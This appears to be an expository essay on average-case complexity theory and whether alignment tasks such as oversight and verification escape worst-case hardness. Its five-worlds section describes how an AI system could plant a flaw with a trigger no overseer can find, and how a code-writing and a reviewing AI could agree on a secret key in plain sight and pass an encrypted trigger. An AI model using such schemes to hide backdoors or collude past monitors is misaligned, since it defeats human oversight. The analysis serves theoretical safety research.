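# Average-Case Hardness and Whether Real Alignment Problems Avoid Hard Instances

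## Worst-case hardness and the three alignment tasks

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory computers need to solve them. Many of its best-known results concern the worst case, giving evidence that no fast method succeeds on every possible input. Average-case complexity studies inputs drawn at random from a specified distribution and allows a method to fail occasionally. The difference matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, because several of the field's central tasks are hard in the worst case. A common reply is that the worst inputs won't come up in practice. Whether this is true depends on facts about the inputs, which complexity theory has tools for stating exactly.

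### Problems, instances and polynomial time

A problem, in this theory, is a general question with blanks in it, and an instance is one way of filling the blanks. The standard example is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. An instance of SAT is a formula whose variables can each be true or false, such as

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z).

Each bracket is a clause, and the question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Here, one such choice is x and z true and y false. A person can check all eight combinations of three variables, but for 300 variables the number of combinations has 91 digits, and no computer will ever check them all.

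An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that takes any instance and returns an answer. It runs in polynomial time if its number of steps, on every instance of length n, stays below a fixed power of n such as n² or n³, up to a constant factor. Theorists use this as a rough stand-in for "fast". When n is 1,000, n² is a million, while 2ⁿ has 302 digits. Because the bound must hold on every instance, an algorithm that quickly solves all formulas of each length except one, and needs 2ⁿ steps for that one, does not run in polynomial time.

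P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. SAT belongs to NP because a satisfying choice of values is such a proof. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with a Sudoku puzzle, which can be hard to fill in but takes seconds to check. The definition of NP doesn't require short proofs for "no" answers, and nobody knows how to give every unsatisfiable formula a short proof that it is unsatisfiable.

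Whether P equals NP has been an open question since 1971, and it was still open on 3 December 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reviewed it in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence that they differ at 96 percent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long SAT takes to solve, and raised it to 96 when the two companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

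### Reductions, and what NP-hardness leaves out

Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer, so any fast algorithm for B also solves A. For example, one reduction translates a map into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The formula has three variables for each country, one per colour. It has one clause for each country, requiring at least one of its colours, and three clauses for each border, forbidding the two neighbours to share red, green or blue. A map with 50 countries and 100 borders becomes a formula with 150 variables and 350 clauses.

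A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved that SAT is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would put all of NP into P. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives this as a better reason to believe P ≠ NP than the long record of failed attempts to find such an algorithm. SAT also reduces to map colouring, the travelling salesman problem, and finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Fortnow counts tens of thousands of problems linked in this way, so either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none do.

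NP-hardness does not show that typical instances are hard. If P ≠ NP, then every polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some instances, but the definition doesn't specify how many or which ones. For example, the reduction from SAT to map colouring turns each formula into a contrived map, in which groups of countries represent variables and clauses. Cartographers may never encounter such a map in practice.

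Hard instances of an NP-hard problem can be very rare. In one example, the inputs are strings of 2m bits, and the answer is "yes" if the first m bits are all zero and the rest encode a satisfiable formula, and "no" otherwise. This problem is NP-hard because writing m zeros in front of a formula is a reduction from SAT. Yet a program that always answers "no" is wrong on at most one string in 2ᵐ, which for m = 100 is less than one in 10³⁰. NP-hardness doesn't guarantee that typical instances are easy, either. If the strings come from a source that always sets the first half to zero, the problem is as hard as SAT.

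A problem can therefore be easy in theory but hard in practice, or the reverse. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that P ≠ NP could hold while SAT solvers work well on the formulas people care about. He made the same distinction in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicting that the new worst-case SAT algorithm behind the October refutation would never beat the method that practical solvers already use.

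### Three alignment tasks as computational problems

Asking whether an alignment task is hard requires stating it as a problem with instances. Three such tasks recur in the debate. Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve. Oversight means judging an AI system's outputs when the overseer, a person or program, has less computing power or knowledge than the system. Verification means proving that a trained neural network has some property.

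| Task | Input | Output | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference | An environment, a record of an agent's behaviour in it (or the agent's internals), and a family of candidate goals | One goal from the family, or a probability for each | The goal accounts for the record and predicts the agent's choices in new situations |
| Oversight | A question, a stronger system's answer, and any argument the system offers | Accept or reject | The overseer accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones, with few errors, on a budget far below the cost of finding the answer |
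| Verification | A network's weights, a set of permitted inputs, and a property that its outputs should have | A proof that the property holds for every permitted input, or an input that violates it | Every proof is valid, every counterexample is genuine, and the procedure finishes in the time available |

As a yes-or-no problem, goal inference means deciding whether any candidate goal makes the recorded actions optimal or close to it. If the environment is given as a complete list of situations and what each action does in them, the problem resembles SAT because there are many candidates but each is quick to check. If it is given as a compact set of rules, like those of chess, checking even one goal may require planning through an enormous number of positions. Fit to the record is also a weak standard. A goal that values all outcomes equally makes every action optimal, so it fits any record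 and predicts nothing. Success therefore has to include predicting actions in new situations.

The asymmetry between yes and no answers in NP problems matters for oversight. If a powerful system tells a weak overseer that a formula is satisfiable and supplies the values, the overseer can check each clause. If the system instead reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, there may be no short proof for the overseer to check, even if the report is true. The claim that a large program contains no security flaw has this second form, as do many of the assurances that people would want from an AI system.

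Verification aims for the same kind of assurance about the network itself. A permitted input that makes the network misbehave is a short proof that the property fails. The search for such an input is therefore in NP whenever running the network and checking its output are fast, and theorists have shown that it is NP-hard for common kinds of network. A safe network has no such input, so it is a "no" instance, and "no" instances may not have short proofs.

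Each task has a strict and a lenient form. For example, an overseer might have to be right about every answer that any system could give, or only about nearly all the answers that one particular system gives. The worst-case theorems apply to the strict form.

### A dispute about human preferences

The two forms conflicted in an exchange on LessWrong, a forum where users have long discussed AI risk. It began with *The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI*, a post by the user 27chaos. FAI stands for "friendly AI", an AI whose actions serve human values. 27chaos, who disclaimed any expertise in complexity theory, had come across a description of the conjecture in the Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard* (2011).

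A unique game is a network of nodes that each take one of k colours, where every link has a constraint that pairs each colour at one end with exactly one permitted colour at the other. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, states that for some number of colours it is NP-hard to tell networks where some colouring satisfies at least 99 percent of the constraints from networks where no colouring satisfies more than 1 percent. The conjecture makes the same claim for percentages arbitrarily close to 100 and 0, though the number of colours may depend on the percentages.

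The conjecture matters because people who cannot solve a problem exactly usually settle for an approximation. Suppose the task is to choose the fewest nodes of a network so that every link has a chosen node at one end. A simple method picks any link with neither end chosen, chooses both ends, and repeats until every link is covered. Any solution must include at least one end of each link picked, so the method never chooses more than twice the minimum number of nodes. One commenter on the post explained that earlier theorems ruled out guarantees better than about 1.3 times the minimum, and that the conjecture would make a factor of two essentially the best that any fast algorithm can guarantee.

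27chaos extended this reasoning to human values. Matter and energy are limited, so even a very powerful AI cannot satisfy every human preference and can only try to satisfy as many as possible. 27chaos treated this task as essentially the same problem as colouring the network, and probably a hard version of it, because human values are numerous, ambiguous and sometimes contradictory. If so, even a poor compromise among them might be too hard to find. 27chaos conceded that some instances escape the conjecture and that people could still judge an AI's code and actions by rules of thumb, but thought such rules were limited too.

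The step from preferences to colouring is the weakest part of the argument, and commenters criticized it. One objected that nobody had shown that "satisfying human values" belongs to the hard class. The same commenter added that the particular values humans have are unlikely to be a worst case, since no adversary picked them with the problem in mind. 27chaos accepted the point about adversaries and asked how likely a best case was.

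The commenter answered that a real constraint problem is likely to have extra structure that an algorithm can exploit, and gave the travelling salesman problem as an example. With arbitrary distances between cities, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour within any fixed multiple of the shortest, unless P = NP. If the distances obey the triangle inequality, so that a detour never shortens a trip, a simple algorithm guarantees a tour at most twice as long as the shortest. The example only partly supports the answer, because finding the shortest tour is still NP-hard under the triangle inequality.

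Others doubted that structure is so dependable. One participant disputed the suggestion that physical problems are local and therefore easier than abstract networks, noting that hard instances of "local" problems do occur in chip and circuit board design. The same participant held that the average instance of most natural NP-complete problems seems about as hard as the worst, but admitted that the evidence was empirical and that stating the idea precisely was itself an open problem. The participant also gave a lower limit on how rare hard instances can be. The number of hard instances of each size must exceed any polynomial in that size, because otherwise a program could store a list of their answers, which theorists strongly doubt is possible for NP-hard problems. This limit is compatible with the string construction above, where the hard instances can be very numerous and still make up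 a vanishing share of the total.

A different objection was that designers can choose which AI to build. No general method decides whether an arbitrary program halts, but it is easy to write a program that provably halts. Similarly, even if no method can check every possible AI, people may still be able to build one they can check. Because the designer picks the instance, this argument does not depend on how instances are distributed in nature.

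Several participants also doubted the conjecture itself, but OpenAI published a proof on 6 October 2026, along with a computer-checked version. According to the abstract in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), the proof reduces 3SAT (SAT with three variables per clause) to unique games in polynomial time. A companion paper proves directly that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve an approximation factor below two for the node-choosing problem unless P = NP.

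The proof settles the worst case but does not refute the reply about structure. It shows hardness only for the networks that the reduction builds from formulas through an elaborate process. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who spent years on the conjecture, called it a "crazy recursive construction" in messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Nobody has given a reason to think that human preferences fit together like that, or shown that the conflicts among them form an easy network.

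### The avoidance claim

The reply about structure generalizes from human preferences to all three tasks. In premises, the avoidance claim runs as follows:

1. The known barriers to goal inference, oversight and verification are worst-case results.
2. Real alignment work draws its instances from natural distributions, the ones that arise in practice.
3. Those distributions put little weight on hard instances.
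4. So the barriers do not bind in real alignment work.

The first premise concerns the theorems, and would not cover a hardness result that held for a stated distribution of instances. The second concerns where instances come from. Verification instances come from the networks that training produces, oversight instances from the answers a given system gives, and goal-inference instances from the behaviour of actual agents. Usually nobody can define the distribution of these instances mathematically.

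The third premise contains two undefined terms. "Little weight" needs a number, and the tolerable number depends on the task. If a system gives a million answers a day, an overseer that misjudges one in a thousand makes a thousand misjudgements daily. "Hard instance" is harder to define, because no single instance of a yes-or-no problem is hard in the theory's sense. For any one formula, a trivial program prints the right answer, even if nobody knows which program it is. Hardness is a property of an infinite family of instances, or of a distribution over them. A problem is average-case hard for a stated distribution if every efficient algorithm fails on a non-negligible share of the instances drawn from it. The third premise needs to be restated in those terms before anyone can test it.

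## Levin's definition of a problem that is easy on average

The average difficulty of a problem such as map colouring depends on how likely each map is. Theorists therefore study distributional problems, each of which pairs a yes-or-no problem with a probability distribution over the instances of each input size n. Colouring the maps in atlases is one distributional problem. Colouring the maps that a reduction builds from random formulas is another, and it may be hard even if the first is easy.

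Leonid Levin founded the theory of distributional problems in a two-page paper, *Average Case Complete Problems* (1986). He defined what makes a distributional problem easy, identified which reductions preserve easiness, and gave one problem to which a large class of others reduce. He explained very little, and much of the later literature explains why he chose those definitions.

### Why expected running time misleads

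The obvious definition counts an algorithm as fast on average if its expected running time is polynomial in the instance size n. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) gives an example in which squaring an algorithm's running time makes it fail this definition. The algorithm takes n steps on almost every instance of size n, but 2ⁿ steps on a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of them. The slow instances add 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the average, so the expected time is about n + 1, which meets the definition. If the running time is squared, a typical instance takes n² steps, which is still fast, but the slow ones take 4ⁿ steps and add 2⁻ⁿ × 4ⁿ = 2ⁿ to the average. For n = 100, the expected time rises from about 101 steps to about 10³⁰.

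Running times routinely get squared. Goldreich's *Notes on Levin's Theory of Average-Case Complexity* points out that this can happen when a programmer moves an algorithm from one standard model of a computer to another, or lets it call a second algorithm that also runs in polynomial time. An algorithm that runs in worst-case polynomial time still does so after such a change, because the square of a polynomial is a polynomial. A definition of "easy on average" should likewise keep counting an algorithm as fast after its running time is squared.

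The median running time does survive them, but it counts too many algorithms as efficient. In *Average-Case Complexity*, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) consider an algorithm that is fast on 70 percent of inputs and takes exponential time on the other 30 percent. Its median is polynomial, yet nobody would call it efficient on typical inputs. Using the 99th percentile instead only replaces one arbitrary threshold with another.

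### Levin's repair

Under Levin's definition, in the form that later authors use, an algorithm with running time T is polynomial on average if, for some fixed ε > 0, the expectation of T^ε is at most a constant times n. The algorithm in Impagliazzo's example meets this definition with ε = 1. Its squared version meets it with ε = 1/2, because taking the square root restores the original running time, whose expectation is n + 1. In general, if T meets the definition with ε, then T^k meets it with ε/k. The algorithm that is slow on 30 percent of inputs does not meet it for any ε, since those inputs contribute 0.3 × 2^(εn) to the expectation, which outgrows any multiple of n.

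Goldreich reports that Levin, when asked to justify the definition, sometimes answers only that it is the natural one. Goldreich's own defence starts from the worst case. An algorithm is polynomial if T ≤ n^c for some c, which is equivalent to T^(1/c) ≤ n. Averaging the first inequality gives the naive definition, and averaging the second gives Levin's. Neither is the more obvious translation of the worst-case definition, but only Levin's is robust.

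The definition is equivalent to requiring that slower instances be rarer in proportion to some power of the time they take. If the expectation of T^ε is at most Cn, the share of instances that need more than t steps is at most Cn/t^ε, because at most 1/k of instances can exceed k times the average. Impagliazzo describes this as a contest between someone who poses problems and someone who solves them. A poser who draws random instances until one needs more than t steps has to draw about t^ε/(Cn) of them, so the poser's effort is at most polynomially smaller than the solver's.

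This condition is stricter than being fast on nearly all inputs, as Gurevich noted in *Average Case Completeness* (1991). Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps except on a share n^(−log n) of inputs, where it takes 2ⁿ. At n = 1,024 the slow share is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but each slow input takes 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, and the algorithm fails Levin's condition. In *Average Case Complexity, Revisited*, Goldreich prefers a definition that this algorithm meets, arguing that anyone who means to ignore rare inputs should ignore them completely. His argument is persuasive when nobody is selecting the instances, but Levin's condition is more useful when someone may search for slow ones.

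### "Don't know" and silent errors

In practice, a user stops the program rather than wait 2ⁿ steps, and records that it gave no answer. This leads to a third equivalent definition, which uses an errorless scheme. Such a scheme takes an instance and a number δ chosen by the user, runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, and returns either the right answer or "don't know". It returns "don't know" on at most a fraction δ of instances.

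An algorithm that meets Levin's definition becomes a scheme if it is stopped at the time t for which Cn/t^ε equals δ. With C = 1, ε = 1/2 and n = 100, a failure rate of 1 percent takes 10⁸ steps, and a rate of 0.1 percent takes 10¹⁰. In the other direction, a scheme becomes an algorithm that meets Levin's definition if it is run with δ = 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on until it gives an answer. The result meets the definition because each round takes longer than the last by at most a constant factor, while the bound on the fraction of instances still unanswered halves.

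A weaker standard allows mistakes. An erring heuristic always gives an answer, but the answer is wrong on at most a fraction δ of instances, and the heuristic doesn't indicate which ones. Any errorless scheme becomes an erring heuristic if it guesses instead of saying "don't know". In 1995 Impagliazzo did not know whether the two standards are equivalent for NP as a whole, and he listed the question as worth exploring.

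Goldreich gives an example in which the weaker standard is very easy to meet. Take a random network in which each pair of nodes is linked with probability 1/2, and ask whether the nodes can be coloured with three colours so that linked nodes always have different colours. With 100 nodes, any three-colouring gives at least 1,617 pairs of nodes the same colour, and it works only if none of those pairs is linked. The chance of that is at most 2⁻¹⁶¹⁷ for a given colouring, and there are only 3¹⁰⁰ colourings, so the chance that any of them works is below one in 10⁴³⁰. A program that prints "no" without reading its input is therefore an excellent erring heuristic. An errorless scheme needs proof before it can answer "no", such as four nodes that are all linked to one another, which rules out three colours. Random networks nearly always contain such a group unless they are very small, so the stricter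 standard can also be met here.

Bogdanov and Trevisan report that some versions of random 3SAT have no known efficient errorless algorithm. Experiments suggest that random 3SAT formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable at about 4.26 clauses per variable. Far above that point, "unsatisfiable" is nearly always the right answer, but an errorless scheme can give it only with a proof. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a scheme that works when the number of clauses is a large enough multiple of n², where n is the number of variables. Setting a variable x to true shortens every clause that contains "not x" to two variables. This leaves enough short clauses to contradict one another, and a fast algorithm for two-variable clauses detects the contradiction. The same test rules out x being false, which proves the formula unsatisfiable. With only ten clauses per variable,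 x appears in about 30 clauses, and setting it leaves too few short clauses to contradict one another.

The same choice of standard applies to overseeing an AI system. Suppose the system gives a million answers a day and 50 of them are harmful. An overseer that accepts everything is wrong on 0.005 percent of answers, so it meets an erring standard of one in 10,000 while catching nothing. An errorless overseer with the same δ would return "don't know" about 100 times a day on average. People could examine those 100 answers, and every harmful answer would be either among them or already rejected. If the mix of answers changes, the errorless overseer may return "don't know" more often, but it is still never wrong about an answer that the original distribution could have produced. The other overseer's error rate could rise to any level without anyone noticing.

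The third premise of the avoidance claim, that natural distributions put little weight on hard instances, therefore has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that the task paired with its natural distribution has an errorless scheme, while the weak version is only that it has a heuristic that sometimes errs. When harmful cases are rare, the weak version can be true but useless, because the heuristic could be wrong on all of them.

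### Which distributions count

The theory cannot cover every distribution, because under some distributions problems are as hard on average as in the worst case. Levin found one, and Li and Vitányi later gave a short proof. In this distribution, the probability of a string halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that prints it, so strings with short descriptions are likely. Suppose a fast algorithm errs on some strings of length n. "The first string of length n on which this algorithm errs" is a short description of one of them, so that string has a probability well above 1/n³. An algorithm that errs with probability below 1/n³ therefore makes no errors on long inputs. If NP were easy on average for this distribution, P would equal NP.

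Levin restricted his theory to computable distributions. A distribution is computable in this sense if an efficient program, given any string, can find the total probability of all the strings up to that one in dictionary order. The uniform distribution and many other simple ones qualify. A distribution is samplable if an efficient randomized program can draw instances from it. Every computable distribution is samplable, since a program can pick a random number between 0 and 1 and search for the string at which the running total passes it. The converse fails if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Such functions can be used to stretch short random strings into long ones that look random. Generating the long strings is easy, but computing the probability of one would reveal whether it is a genuine random string or a stretched one.

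Goldreich argues that the samplable class contains every natural distribution, because some efficient process presumably generates the instances people encounter. Training is such a process, since it turns random starting weights into a network when the data is fixed. Trained networks therefore have a samplable distribution, even though nobody can write down its formula.

The theory fits oversight less well because it allows the solver at least as much time as the sampler, plus a polynomial margin. An overseer usually has far less computing power than the system it judges, so a problem may be easy on average in the theory's sense and still require more computation than the overseer has.

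### Reductions that respect probability

Average-case theory needs reductions for the same reason worst-case theory does, but its reductions must meet an extra condition. In a reduction from a problem with distribution D to a problem with distribution D′, the probability that a random instance from D maps to y must be at most p(n) times the probability of y under D′, for every instance y of the second problem and a fixed polynomial p. When this holds, theorists say that D′ dominates the distribution of the mapped instances. The condition prevents a reduction from sending common instances of one problem to very rare instances of the other.

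Without the domination condition, a good algorithm for the second problem might not help with the first, because the algorithm may fail on a small set of instances and the reduction might send everything there. Domination limits this. If a set has probability β under D′, a translated instance lands in it with probability at most p(n) × β. If p(n) is 1,000 and the user will tolerate failure on 1 percent of instances, running the algorithm with δ set to one in 100,000 is enough. The same inequality bounds how much an optimizer that selects among random instances can concentrate on the ones where the algorithm fails.

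Ordinary NP-hardness proofs tend to break this condition. In the earlier example, writing m zeros in front of a formula made each instance 2ᵐ times rarer among uniformly random strings. Levin and Venkatesan, in *An Average Case NP-complete Graph Coloring Problem*, observe that typical reductions rely on gadgets, special structures that occur in only a negligible fraction of instances.

### A complete problem

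A distributional problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Levin's example is Tiling. An instance consists of a set of permitted square tiles with a letter at each corner, a row of matching tiles, and a size n. The task is to extend the row to an n-by-n square in which all adjoining letters match. A random process lays the row one tile at a time, choosing uniformly among the tiles that fit. Levin proved that if Tiling is easy on average, so is every NP problem with a computable distribution. Other problems reduce to Tiling because a row can describe a computer's memory at one moment, and the matching rule then forces the next row to describe the next moment.

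The proof is easier to follow for another complete problem, bounded halting. An instance consists of a checking program M, an input x and a time limit t, and the question is whether some proposed proof would make M accept x within t steps. In the worst-case theory the reduction is trivial, because every NP problem comes with a checking program, which the reduction writes next to x. But this reduction violates domination if D is far from uniform. A 1,000-bit string might have probability 1/4 under D, but it has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under the uniform distribution on strings of that length.

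Levin's solution amounts to compressing x first, so that likely strings receive short codes. The method lists all strings in dictionary order and gives each one a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability. In an example of Goldreich's, the string 1011 occupies the stretch from 0.5 to about 0.684, or from 0.10000 to 0.10101111 in binary. Both binary numbers begin with 10 after the point, so the code is 10, with an extra 1 in front to show that the string has been compressed. The string has probability 0.18 under D, and three random bits match its code 110 with probability 0.125. In general, random bits match a string's code at least about half as often as D produces the string, apart from a polynomial factor for recording lengths. The reduction then replaces M with a program M′ that recovers x from its code and runs M on it. M′ now contains everything peculiar to D, and the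 rest of the instance looks random.

This is a statement about large n, and the constants can be enormous. A random instance contains the program M′ with probability roughly 1 in 2ᴸ, where L is the length of M′ in bits. Because L does not grow with n, 2ᴸ counts as a constant, but for a program of only 1,000 bits it is about 10³⁰¹. Completeness is evidence about how problems relate in principle, but it gives no useful estimate for instances of a given size.

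### From uniform inputs to every samplable distribution

Levin's theorem left open whether samplable distributions could be harder than computable ones. *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances than Picking Uniformly* (Impagliazzo and Levin, 1990) proves that if every NP problem is easy on average for uniformly random inputs, then every NP problem is easy on average for every samplable distribution, provided that the algorithms may use randomness.

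The proof starts with the sampler, a program S that turns random bits r into an instance S(r). The problem "given r, is the answer for S(r) yes?" has uniformly random inputs, so by assumption it is easy on average. But the solver sees only the instance, and r may contain more information. If S multiplies two random primes and the question concerns the factors of the product, anyone who has r can read off the primes, but a solver given only the product has to factor it. Impagliazzo and Levin, paraphrasing an earlier paper, describe this as the difference between generating problems that are hard for someone else and generating problems that are hard for oneself.

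The solver therefore has to work backwards from an instance x to random bits that could have produced it. It can check any candidate by running S, so this is an NP search problem, and the assumption that NP is easy for uniform inputs rules out one-way functions. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby had shown that without one-way functions, the solver can also draw almost uniformly from all the strings r that lead to x. The uniformity matters because an inverter that favoured certain strings might keep returning the few on which the algorithm for the new problem fails. Bogdanov and Trevisan calculate that if the inverter's output is within δ/3 of the ideal distribution and the algorithm for the new problem fails on at most δ/3 of its inputs, the combination fails on at most δ of its inputs.

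The proof published in 1990 merges the two steps. Its reduction compresses x with a random hash function, a scrambling rule that rarely gives two strings the same code. The right code length depends on the probability of x, which may be infeasible to compute, so the reduction guesses the length and tries again when the guess is bad.

By the theorem, if NP is easy for uniform inputs, no efficient process can generate hard instances of any NP problem, and the avoidance claim holds for every NP task with a samplable distribution, at least up to polynomial factors. Levin and Venkatesan say that in such a world the question of P versus NP "becomes academic". If some efficient process can generate hard instances of some NP problem, then bounded halting is hard on uniformly random inputs. Which case holds is still an open question. De Haan's March 2026 lecture, *Average-case complexity and Impagliazzo's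 Five Worlds*, presents this question as the average-case counterpart of P versus NP, and the answer separates two of the five worlds in the lecture's title.

The theorem applies to NP as a whole, not to individual problems. Three-colouring is easy for uniformly random networks, but that is no reason to expect it to be easy for networks from another source.

### Few natural problems fit

Bogdanov and Trevisan call their complete problem "somewhat artificial" and describe applying the theory to natural problems as an outstanding open question. They kept that judgement when they revised their survey in 2021. They compare the situation to the study of approximation before the 1990s, when theorists had no general tool for proving that approximate answers are hard to find.

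A few complete problems look fairly natural. An instance of the one Levin and Venkatesan found consists of a random directed network, a random list of permitted three-node patterns and a number l. The task is to colour the links red, green or yellow, leaving exactly l blank, so that every three nodes form a permitted pattern. But nobody had studied this problem before Levin and Venkatesan needed it. In his notes, Goldreich suggests subset sum as a better target for a completeness proof. The task in subset sum is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total, and he reports that nobody has proved it complete for uniformly random numbers.

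Livne (2010), in *All Natural NP-Complete Problems Have Average-Case Complete Versions*, showed that every natural NP-complete problem becomes average-case complete when paired with a suitable computable distribution. The distributions are contrived, however, and Goldreich took the result as a reason to doubt that "computable" is a good stand-in for "natural".

A simpler argument gives a similar conclusion for samplable distributions. If any NP problem is hard on average for some samplable distribution, then so is every NP-hard problem, because a program can draw hard instances of the first problem and translate them into the second. The search for an input that makes a neural network misbehave is NP-hard, so if such an NP problem exists, some efficient program produces networks that are hard to verify. This result does not establish whether ordinary training is such a program.

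## Impagliazzo's five worlds and the evidence for each

Levin's theory leaves open whether P equals NP and whether any efficient process can generate hard instances of an NP problem. Impagliazzo added two more questions, from cryptography, and described five possible worlds, one for each consistent set of answers. Nobody has proved which one we live in. This matters for oversight because each world puts a different limit on the flaws an overseer can find.

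### The five worlds

The first cryptographic question is whether one-way functions exist. A function f is one-way if an efficient program can compute f(x) from x, but every efficient program given f(x) for a random x almost always fails to find an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is the best-known candidate. The second is whether public-key cryptography is possible, which Impagliazzo equates with whether two strangers can agree on a secret while an eavesdropper reads every message.

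| World | What is true in it | What would prove that it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something equivalent in practice | An efficient algorithm for one NP-hard problem |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but all are easy on average for every samplable distribution | A fast method for nearly all random instances of an average-case complete problem, plus a worst-case lower bound for some NP problem |
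| Pessiland | Some NP problem is hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | A method that inverts every candidate one-way function, plus an average-case lower bound for some NP problem |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | A proof that some function is one-way, plus a way to break every scheme for agreeing on a secret in public |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | A proof that one such scheme is secure |

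Impagliazzo illustrates the worlds with the story of the teacher who told the young Gauss's class to add the numbers from 1 to 100. In his version the teacher, Grouse, wants revenge, so he looks for a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer he can later show to the class. In Algorithmica, there is no such problem. In Heuristica, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that occupies Gauss for more than a day. In Pessiland, he can easily stump Gauss but can't solve the problems himself. In Minicrypt, he can start from an answer and build the problem around it. In Cryptomania, he and a favourite pupil can talk in front of the whole class and agree on a problem that both can answer but Gauss can't.

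### What an overseer could do in each world

Impagliazzo wrote about algorithms and cryptography, so the conclusions here about oversight are inferences from his definitions. They assume that the overseer can quickly recognize a flaw, such as an input that makes a program leak a password, once someone points it out. Finding a flaw is then an NP search problem.

In Algorithmica, an overseer could find any flaw it could recognize, and if the search found nothing, the work would contain no such flaw. The search might still be too slow to use. Similarly, the cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin that almost all cryptography would be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice".

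In Heuristica, the overseer could find the flaw except in instances that take about as much computation to produce as to solve. A system could produce such instances if it had far more computing power than the overseer. Solving times can also grow without hostile intent. Impagliazzo supposes that solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and that each solution suggests the next problem. If the first problem takes time T to think up, it takes 2T to solve, so the second has taken 3T to reach and may take 6T to solve. The total triples at every step, and after 20 steps it is about 3.5 billion times T. A long research project in which each result builds on the last could follow this pattern.

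In Pessiland, the overseer would face hard instances that nobody can produce with a known answer. Suppose an AI system runs an efficient process that turns random bits into a program and a flaw hidden in it. Without one-way functions, the overseer could usually work back from the program to random bits that would produce it, and running the process on those bits would reveal a flaw. The overseer could therefore usually find planted flaws if it knew the process and had comparable computing power, but both parties might miss accidental flaws. Impagliazzo also mentions that, without one-way functions, an observer could learn to predict an unknown algorithm on typical inputs by watching what it does, in average polynomial time. An overseer could do this with an AI system, though the predictions might fail on unusual inputs.

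In Minicrypt, a program's author could plant a flaw whose trigger nobody else can find. The author picks a random x, computes y = f(x) with a one-way function f, and writes a program that behaves well unless it receives an input that f maps to y. The program contains f and y but not x, so anyone who finds an input that triggers the bad behaviour has inverted f. If the code is readable, an overseer may still notice the comparison with y and reject the program without knowing the trigger.

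In Cryptomania, two AI systems could also share such a flaw under supervision. A system that writes code and another that reviews it could agree on a secret key in messages the overseer reads, and the first could then encrypt the trigger and send it to the second. The overseer might notice that the messages look like noise, but couldn't decode them.

The claim that real alignment problems avoid hard instances therefore holds for NP tasks in Algorithmica and Heuristica. In the other three worlds, it depends on whether ordinary training or software development generates such instances.

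### Deriving average-case hardness from worst-case hardness

To exclude Heuristica, theorists would have to prove that if NP is hard in the worst case, it is also hard on average. They have proved the same implication for some individual problems, of which the simplest is computing the permanent of a square table of numbers. To do this, one picks an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for all possible picks. A table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has permanent ad + bc. Computing permanents is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

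Suppose a program computes permanents correctly for 99 percent of 2-by-2 tables, using arithmetic modulo 11, where only the remainder after division by 11 counts. It may fail on the table A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), whose permanent is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10. To get the answer anyway, draw a random table R, say with rows (5, 1) and (2, 7), and run the program on three other tables:

- A + R, with rows (6, 3) and (5, 0), has permanent 15, which is 4 modulo 11.
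- A + 2R, with rows (0, 4) and (7, 7), has permanent 28, which is 6.
- A + 3R, with rows (5, 5) and (9, 3), has permanent 60, which is 5.

The permanent of A + tR is a quadratic function of t, so three values determine it. Its value at t = 0 is 3×4 − 3×6 + 5 = −1, or 10 modulo 11, which is the permanent of A. Each of the three tables, taken alone, is uniformly random, so the chance that the program errs on at least one is at most 3 percent. Repeating the procedure with new random tables and taking the most common answer makes the risk as small as desired. An n-by-n table needs n + 1 queries, so this simple version requires an error rate well below 1/n. This procedure, called a random self-reduction, turns a program that succeeds on nearly all tables into one that succeeds on every table. It doesn't show which of the five worlds we live in, because the permanent isn't known to be in NP.

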